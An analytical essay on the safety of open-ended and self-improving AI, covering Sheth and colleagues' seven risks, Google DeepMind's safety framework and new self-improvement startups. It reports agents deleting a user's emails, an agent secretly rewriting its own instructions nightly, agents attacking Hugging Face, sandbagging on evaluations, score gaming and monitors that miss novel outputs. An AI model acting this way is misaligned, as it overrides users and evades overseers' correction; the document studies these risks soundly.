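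Problems can also emerge when every part is safe. Two systems that are each open-ended on their own might both stop being open-ended when they interact, and people could then lose the ability to respond to new challenges. Since some failures may be impossible to foresee, Hughes and colleagues want systems whose safety is "anti-fragile", meaning that it improves in response to failures. This makes sense when people can repair the damage, as when an exchange changes its trading rules after a sudden market crash. It is much less reassuring for irreversible failures, because people may have no chance to apply what they learn.

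### Does learnability make a system safe?

Hughes and colleagues connect safety to their definition of open-endedness through human understanding. Once people can no longer follow a system, it stops being open-ended to them, and it may also be unsafe because they cannot guide it. Researchers who care only about open-endedness therefore have a reason to work on understanding. However, a learnable system is not necessarily safe.

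A person can learn from a harmful artifact. Suppose a system designs a series of poisons, and a chemist who studies them gets steadily better at predicting the next designs while later ones keep surprising her. The system would be open-ended to her and also very dangerous. Learnability could even increase the danger, because understanding a poison makes it easier to produce.

Learnability means that the chemist's forecasts of harm improve with experience if her loss function includes harm, but her predictions of toxicity may never improve if it covers only the shape of the molecules. The definition also assumes an observer who cannot interfere with the system, and better forecasts help prevent harm only if someone can act on them in time.

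A loss of learnability is better understood as a possible warning sign than as proof that a system is dangerous. Average Go players cannot follow AlphaZero's best play, but this harms no one because the moves affect only the game. If experts stop getting better at predicting a system while it continues to act in the world, they have good reason to slow it down.

### Seven risks, mostly argued

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the dangers in *Position*, the version of *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They identify seven risks, which they support with argument, other people's research and reported incidents rather than experiments of their own.

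| Risk | Why it might arise | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Some later artifact is always harder to predict | The definition itself, and an agent that deleted emails |
| Loss of control | There is no fixed goal to steer by, and guidance goes out of date | Argument |
| Misalignment | The system's values can shift, and parts that are safe alone can combine badly | An analogy with evolution, and an agent that edited its own instructions |
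| Poor traceability | Small early differences grow, so results are hard to reproduce or explain | Research on evolutionary search |
| Wasted resources | A long search may find nothing useful | FunSearch needed about a million iterations for a packing method |
| Harm to society | New artifacts may outpace institutions, mislead people or change their values | Historical comparison, and research on models that mislead evaluators |
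| Trade-offs | Speed, novelty and safety compete | The growth of an online registry of agent skills |

The incidents involve OpenClaw, an AI agent with a public registry of add-on skills. One user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software that condenses it dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. The user could not stop it remotely. In another case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

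The email incident is weak evidence about open-endedness. The agent was pursuing an ordinary task and lost an instruction, which could happen to any long-running agent. The edited file is more relevant, because the agent changed the mechanism that was supposed to guide it. Sheth and colleagues present such agents as precursors and do not claim they are fully open-ended.

They also claim that open-ended systems, unlike ordinary AI, have no fixed objective. This is truer of novelty search than of most current systems. SIMA 2 and the Darwin Gödel Machine both improve against scores that somebody chose, so they can game those scores as well as produce things their developers did not expect.

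### A safety judgement that expires

For Sheth and colleagues, safety is a property that changes over time and cannot be settled once before release. Let $h(A_{t'})$ be the harm done by a future artifact, and let $M_t$ be what the observer's model has learned by time $t$. The estimated risk is

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t],$$

and the artifact is acceptably safe if this is no more than a limit $\epsilon$. The safety judgement fails to carry over to later artifacts when

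$$\exists\, t < t' < t^* : \quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

For example, suppose the risk limit is 0.05. After ten artifacts, reviewers estimate a risk of 0.01 for the 11th and 0.2 for the 500th. Their approval of the 11th should not extend to the 500th.

This formula misses the more worrying case. Both estimates depend on what the reviewers know at time $t$, so they already expect the 500th artifact to be a problem and can plan another check. The greater danger is that they estimate 0.01 for both, and only discover after the 400th that the risk of the 500th is really 0.2. A formula for that case would compare two estimates of the same artifact at different times:

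$$\exists\, t < s < t^* : \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_s(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

Even this version relies on someone noticing in time, because reviewers who never revise their estimate will find out only when harm occurs.

Novelty alone does not mean that a safety judgement will become outdated, because an artifact can be harder to predict without being more harmful. A system that composes ever stranger music, for example, might stay safe indefinitely. Sheth and colleagues similarly say that alignment requires a notion of human values, which novelty and learnability do not provide. The formula therefore describes a way safety can fail, but showing that a particular system will fail this way requires separate evidence.

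Limiting the risk from each artifact can also leave the total risk high. If every artifact has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident, a system that produces a million artifacts has a 63% chance of causing at least one such accident. Open-ended systems run for a long time and may produce huge numbers of artifacts, so they need a limit on the risk of the whole run.

### Speed, novelty and safety

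Sheth and colleagues argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety "necessarily degrades the third", where speed is the rate at which the system produces artifacts. They want developers to state the balance they have chosen. Art and games can tolerate more exploration, while drug discovery and medicine may require a slower search and smaller departures from what people already know.

Such a trade-off is plausible when review capacity is fixed. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week and takes half an hour to check a familiar artifact and two hours to check an unfamiliar one. It can check 80 familiar artifacts a week but only 20 unfamiliar ones. If the system makes 80 unfamiliar artifacts a week, the team must slow it down, restrict its novelty or leave 60 unchecked.

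But better checking can relax the limit. In formal mathematics, a computer can check a proof quickly however surprising it is, so a faster search need not produce more errors. The claim that improvement in two respects always makes the third worse is therefore too strong.

The evidence for it is also thin. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, its registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. These figures fit the idea that safety work lagged behind growth, but showing that speed was the cause would require comparing the registry with one that grew more slowly or had stricter checks.

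### Proposed remedies and replies to critics

Sheth and colleagues present their proposed remedies as directions for research. They start with continuous oversight, in which people examine artifacts and decide which ones the system may build on. Because people cannot examine everything, lightweight automatic monitors would screen all the outputs and pass suspicious ones to more capable reviewers. But a monitor built around earlier artifacts is most likely to miss those that do not resemble them, which are the kind an open-ended system is meant to produce.

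Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system and may be open-ended themselves. This might help the overseers recognise new dangers, but people would then have to understand and control two unpredictable systems instead of one.

Another remedy is to confine the search to a small region around behaviour known to be safe. If the region stays fixed, the system will eventually run out of new things to find. If the region expands around each artifact that reviewers approve, a long series of small steps can lead far from anything the reviewers originally judged safe. People can easily miss such gradual change, as with the agent that rewrote its instructions a little each night.

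A budget for novelty or complexity, which limits how much one artifact can differ from the last, has the same weakness, but it slows the drift and gives people time to notice it. Of the proposals, it comes closest to guaranteeing that the next output will not be too surprising. Fixed rules that the system must never break are a useful addition, but people can write them only for harms they have thought of.

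Sheth and colleagues also want alignment to adapt, with developers updating the system's goals and rewards as it changes. They acknowledge that existing methods mostly suit systems with a limited task. Their warning that people's preferences may adapt to what the system produces suggests a further problem. If developers then update the system to match those preferences, they could reinforce the drift they meant to correct.

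Testing would have to continue throughout the system's life and cover the whole process, since the results for one version may not apply to the next. Open-ended methods can help. The best-tested tool that Sheth and colleagues mention is Rainbow Teaming, which evolves prompts that make a chat model respond unsafely. However, its developers used it on chat models, not on systems that keep changing.

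The paper answers three opposing views, one of which is that groups of agents may develop cooperative behaviour without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled settings may not last in longer or less constrained ones. This is a fair answer, particularly as agents can cooperate to cause harm.

Some argue that open-ended search makes models more robust by finding their weaknesses. Others accept this but say the same search can produce failures that are harder to predict.

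Sheth and colleagues respond less satisfactorily to sceptics who think that open-ended systems may be impossible to constrain effectively, or that constraints would remove their benefits. They answer that early safety analysis can preserve the benefits and prevent excessive regulation later. This assumes that the analysis will lead to constraints that work, which the sceptics doubt. If the sceptics are right, it might be sensible to avoid deploying such systems where failures would be severe. Sheth and colleagues also write that the risks must be addressed before further development, yet deny that development should be broadly constrained. They do not say which findings would justify a delay.

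### What Google DeepMind has committed to

Unlike the 2024 position paper, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is company policy. It sets rules for severe risks from the company's most capable models. Its general rules have no separate category for open-ended systems. The closest is machine-learning research and development (ML R&D), which covers models that can do AI research. The company is concerned that such abilities, if poorly managed, could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks in general.

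The framework relies on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind (2025, later updated) says that in April 2026 it added a lower set of tracked capability levels in some areas, including ML R&D and misalignment, to catch significant risks earlier.

Google DeepMind may consider how much AI is speeding up its own research, as well as test results, when judging how close it is to the critical levels for ML R&D. This is a sensible precaution for a company whose head says that AI is helping to build its next models. Research progress is harder to fake than a test score, and it would reflect what a whole system of models and tools can do.

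The timing of the checks suits open-ended systems less well. Google DeepMind checks for important changes in a model's capabilities after post-training, which is further training of an already trained model. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting the software around an unchanged language model, so there was no training run to prompt a new check. The framework partly addresses this by testing models with the extra software and computing power that people are likely to add, but the testers would have to anticipate what a long search might find.

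When a model reaches a critical level for ML R&D, the framework also requires the company to show that measures such as monitoring have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This requirement applies to external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, but "not further development". A system that improves itself acts, searches and changes during development. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were still in a test environment.

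The gap may be smaller in practice. Google DeepMind could classify a self-improving agent with wide access to its computers as a high-risk internal deployment. It also says it applies safety and security measures throughout a model's life, including during training. It has separate security requirements to prevent the theft or unauthorised alteration of a model. However, the company decides what counts as high-risk.

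*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticises that reliance on the company's own judgement. It welcomes the tracked levels but finds the new governance section thin and the external accountability limited. Some outside scrutiny does take place. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing and on AI control, which includes monitoring the model and preventing harmful actions. It also covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, in which a model recognises a test and does worse on purpose. Such a model would undermine capability levels of any kind, because the company chooses protections largely by how well its models perform in tests.

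## How the agenda was received

ICML's programme lists the 2024 position paper as a fifteen-minute oral presentation on 25 July, in a session on agents and world modelling. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gives talks to only a small share of accepted papers. The paper's title carried the label "Position", used for papers that argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The talk is therefore good evidence that reviewers found the argument worth hearing, but weak evidence that they agreed with it.

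### Researchers used the definition more than the claim

Later papers mostly cite Hughes and colleagues for their definition of open-endedness. The ROTATE paper applies the definition's two conditions to its own training method, the ASAL paper uses only novelty, and Zhu and Van Roy propose a different definition. None of them tests whether superintelligence has to be open-ended, which can't be tested directly while no superintelligence exists. Critics could still challenge the steps of the argument, but few seem to have done so in print.

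The paper was also taught in a University of Freiburg seminar in the winter of 2024–25. Students had to state its definition of open-endedness, explain what foundation models lack, and pick one of its four routes to open-endedness: reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatic generation of tasks, or evolutionary algorithms, according to the university's *Questions for the seminar paper "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence"*. One seminar is a small sign of uptake, and students were asked to explain the paper more than to criticize it.

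*Evolution and the Knightian Blind Spot of Machine Learning* gives a reason to do similar research that does not depend on superintelligence. Knightian uncertainty is economists' term for uncertainty that cannot be quantified. Reinforcement learning usually leaves it out, and its agents often fail in situations their designers did not foresee. Few people would expect a self-driving car trained only in the United States to cope in Britain, yet American tourists drive there. Evolution also produces species that thrive in places their ancestors never encountered. The paper recommends looking for the mechanism behind this adaptability in open-endedness and artificial life.

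This case is more modest than the 2024 one and in some ways stronger, because fragile AI is already a problem. But invasive species are a sample biased toward success, since people notice the arrivals that spread and overlook those that die out. A biological population can absorb such losses, but a car company can't accept a few thousand crashes to find a driving policy that works in Britain.

The fullest reply from safety researchers came from Sheth and colleagues, whose 2025 workshop version, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, echoed the title of the paper it answered. Others criticised related work, as Byrnes did with Silver and Sutton's essay. No prominent safety researcher outside the field seems to have published a full rebuttal of the claim that ASI must be open-ended. The absence of one is hard to interpret, because someone who expects superintelligence to be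 dangerous however people build it has little reason to argue about whether it would be open-ended.

Press coverage of the paper was thin too. The Decoder, an AI news site, summarized it carefully and then remarked that Google's Gemini "does not yet offer such breakthrough innovations" and could barely keep up with OpenAI's GPT-4. This was a fair contrast between the laboratory's ambitions and its product in 2024, but not an objection to the paper's argument, because Hughes and colleagues had already said that a model trained on fixed data would not be open-ended.

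### What Google DeepMind adopted

Google DeepMind's announcements of Genie make weaker claims than the position paper, and they are about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks much as a person can, whereas ASI would outdo every human.

| Statement | Goal | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper, June 2024 | ASI | Any ASI must be open-ended |
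| Genie 3, August 2025 | AGI | World models are a key stepping stone, because agents can train in them without limit |
| Project Genie, January 2026 | AGI | AGI needs systems that can cope with the diversity of the real world |
| Genie 4, October 2026 | AGI | Simulating the world is crucial, and also useful for robots, agents and new interactive products |

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 announcement (2025) comes closest to the researchers' vocabulary. It refers to an "unlimited curriculum" and mentions the laboratory's earlier simulations for open-ended learning. As IBTimes UK's *Genie 3 Is Here* notes, the announcement was co-written by Parker-Holder, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. But it uses "stepping stone" to mean a planned stage on the way to a known goal, which is nearly the opposite of how Stanley and Lehman used the phrase, for results whose later use nobody foresaw.

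In the Project Genie post, Rivas and colleagues come closest to stating a necessary condition when they write that building AGI "requires systems that navigate the diversity of the real world". This requirement concerns how many situations a system can handle, so a household robot that could find its way round any kitchen would meet it without making anything new. The position paper's requirement is that a system keep producing surprises.

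By October 2026, coverage gave more prominence to products. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4* quotes the company on "safe, infinitely variable simulations" that could train robots and agents or lead to new interactive experiences. Suggested uses include film prototypes and history lessons in which students talk to the people in a painting. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* adds that the company still sees such worlds as a possible training ground for agents like SIMA. SIMA 2's developers also describe robotics as its eventual application.

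Google DeepMind's projects match the 2024 paper more closely than its statements do. SIMA 2 combines three of the paper's four routes, since it learns by reinforcement from tasks that another model generates, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve follow the evolutionary route. This is weak evidence that the paper influenced the projects, because FunSearch came before it and the SIMA 2 team does not cite it. Several groups in one laboratory could easily arrive at similar methods because the same tools had become available to all of them.

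DeepMind has no single view of how much more is needed to reach superintelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* cites a discussion between DeepMind's Adam Brown and Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as a sign that some DeepMind researchers still expect a lot of progress from language models. The company funds an open-endedness team and uses some of its ideas, but it has not adopted the team's central claim.

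### The games industry

Google's introduction of Project Genie affected the valuations of many game companies, according to TechSpot, although Google had not designed it to disrupt gaming. At the 2026 GDC, the game industry's main conference, DeepMind's Alexandre Moufarek said that Genie 3 was still far from being able to produce a game. He hoped to let developers experiment with it, but AGI remained the main goal.

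The doubts about Genie are practical. A game developer needs a world that players can leave and return to, and needs to be able to fix a single fault in it. Genie generates a stream of images, so there is no stored wall or character to fix. TechSpot also expects copyright disputes and names Nintendo as a company that might sue. The makers of EVE Online are working with DeepMind on agents that play their game, not on generating one.

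Companies have been buying world models for ordinary commercial reasons. The Indian Express, citing TechCrunch, reported that the chip-maker AMD had bought World Labs, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, for $8.2 billion, and that the car-maker Rivian had bought a simulation company to test self-driving. These deals show demand for simulators, but a simulator can be worth billions without being open-ended, and a company can buy one without having a view on superintelligence.

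### Where the researchers went

Rocktäschel, who had led the open-endedness team, now works on its ideas at Recursive Superintelligence, a company he co-founded. It was about four months old in April 2026 and announced itself in May. GV, one of its lead investors, lists eight co-founders in its post *Recursive Superintelligence*: Rocktäschel, Clune, Richard Socher (the chief executive), Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian and Tim Shi. Four employees had written the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune.

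Recursive's slogan closely follows the position paper, which proposed combining foundation models with open-ended algorithms as the fastest path to ASI. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) quotes the slogan, which describes the fastest path as AI that "recursively improves itself" through open-ended algorithms. Recursive wants to automate AI research first and apply the method to other sciences later. GV describes the first target as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which no one could measure.

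The role of people has changed more. Hughes and colleagues put human observers first and wanted people to understand and guide the system. Tech.eu describes Recursive as betting on AI that improves by analysing its own performance without human intervention. According to GV, the system will identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. GV also says the experiments will be about improving safely, and the company may keep tighter control than its investors' publicity suggests. Still, a system that writes its own benchmarks can make them easier or leave out tasks it does badly.

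Rocktäschel explains the aim with the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with it or connect its parts. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that Recursive wants to break through this barrier by automating the whole scientific method. But if people are already failing to absorb new results, a machine that produces them faster will help only if it can also explain them in a way people can learn from.

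Clune has defended his part in the company publicly. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says that he has lost sleep over the question for years, and gives three reasons:

- Superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, and he thinks the benefits are likely to outweigh the harm.
- He believes it is "inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI", so careful people should be among those who build it.
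- Open-ended search can make AI safer by finding its weaknesses. Rainbow Teaming, which he cites, is an example that has worked on chat models.

The argument depends mostly on the second reason, which is also the easiest to dispute. Even if somebody is bound to build self-improving AI, a well-funded company can affect when it happens, and so how long safety researchers have to prepare. Clune promises to prioritise safety and to put more effort into it as the technology grows more powerful, but he does not name a result that would make Recursive stop.

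Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind in January 2026, the company confirmed to Kahn (2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). Silver did not co-write the 2024 paper, and he is more hostile to human data than those who did. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build what a person familiar with his thinking called an "endlessly learning superintelligence". In September it added six people it calls co-founders, four of them from DeepMind (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). One, Junhyuk Oh, has used AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that Ineffable will automate some of its own research. If so, both companies favor using AI to improve AI, though they disagree about human data.

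A third company, Discovery Loop, followed a change of leadership at Google DeepMind. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become the laboratory's chairman and the chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, and Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). At the same time Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, left to found the new company with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. They will first try to automate large-scale machine-learning experiments, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports. Neither account connects these changes with open-endedness, but Kavukcuoglu now oversees both the Gemini models and frontier research, so he has a large say in how much room the open-endedness team gets.

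The team continues under Raileanu, who came from Meta and whom Air Street Press describes as its lead and a senior staff research scientist. She has kept the team's interest in problems nobody has posed yet, but she presents AI and human researchers as complementary, with people going deep in one field while a model searches across many. Her view is quite different from that of a company betting on doing without human intervention.

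None of the 2024 paper's other seven authors is among the announced founders of Recursive, Ineffable or Discovery Loop. Their recent work is easier to trace than their current jobs. Parker-Holder presented Genie 3 for Google DeepMind in August 2025, Dennis co-wrote the 2025 study of goal misgeneralisation, and Hughes still gave talks on the agenda that year. Less public information is available about Behbahani, Mavalankar, Schaul and Yuge Shi.

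### What the money shows

| Company | Reported funding | Stated approach |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million, at a valuation of $4.65 billion | Open-ended algorithms that let AI improve AI |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, at a valuation of $5 billion | Reinforcement learning instead of human data |
| Discovery Loop | $1 billion | Automated experiments, first in machine learning |

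These three sums make up most of the more than $3 billion that went into recursive self-improvement in half a year, according to Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report. Huxiu attributes the rush to investors' fear that training ever larger models on human data is bringing smaller returns. GV, the venture-capital arm of Google's parent Alphabet, led Recursive's round with Greycroft, and Google Cloud has a partnership to supply Ineffable with computing power. Alphabet can therefore profit from the agenda even if Google DeepMind does not pursue it.

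A high valuation is compatible with a very low chance of success. An investor who thought a working self-improving AI would make Recursive worth $500 billion could justify its $4.65 billion valuation with about a 1% chance of success, ignoring delays and later share issues. The investors were also paying for reputation, since Recursive had fewer than 30 people when it launched. Amplify Partners, another investor, cites Clune's earlier research, including POET. POET is good evidence that Clune has original ideas, but the novelty it could generate was limited.

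Recursive committed $410 million, nearly two thirds of what it had raised, to a multi-year deal for computing power with Amazon's cloud business, and called it the smallest such deal it would sign (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). This suggests that Recursive's founders expect open-ended search to be expensive, but it is not evidence that the search will find much.

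Outsiders disagree about how close the goal is. In the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). That works out to about 5% a year for the first two years and, if it has not happened by then, about 18% a year for the next three. These figures are his personal estimate, and he has a stake in the answer.

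Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, was more doubtful. He told Schlak that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is still poor at judging its own results. "The real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification," he said. This is close to Raileanu's complaint about the missing signal. Schmidhuber, who proposed the original Gödel machine, expects the barriers to fall but thinks the real leap will come when robots can build more robots. If he is right, Google DeepMind's interest in robotics may matter more than the race to automate AI research on computers.

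In July, Recursive said in an announcement published by Amazon that its automated research system could already "outperform years of human optimization" and that the advantage would compound. That would be impressive, but Raileanu argues that agents are already fairly good at improving what somebody can measure. The compounding is a forecast, and long-running agents have often levelled off. In October, Huxiu reported that Recursive had produced no verifiable results and that no company had yet closed the loop. Hughes and colleagues had written in 2024 that there might be "only a few remaining steps" to open-endedness with foundation models.
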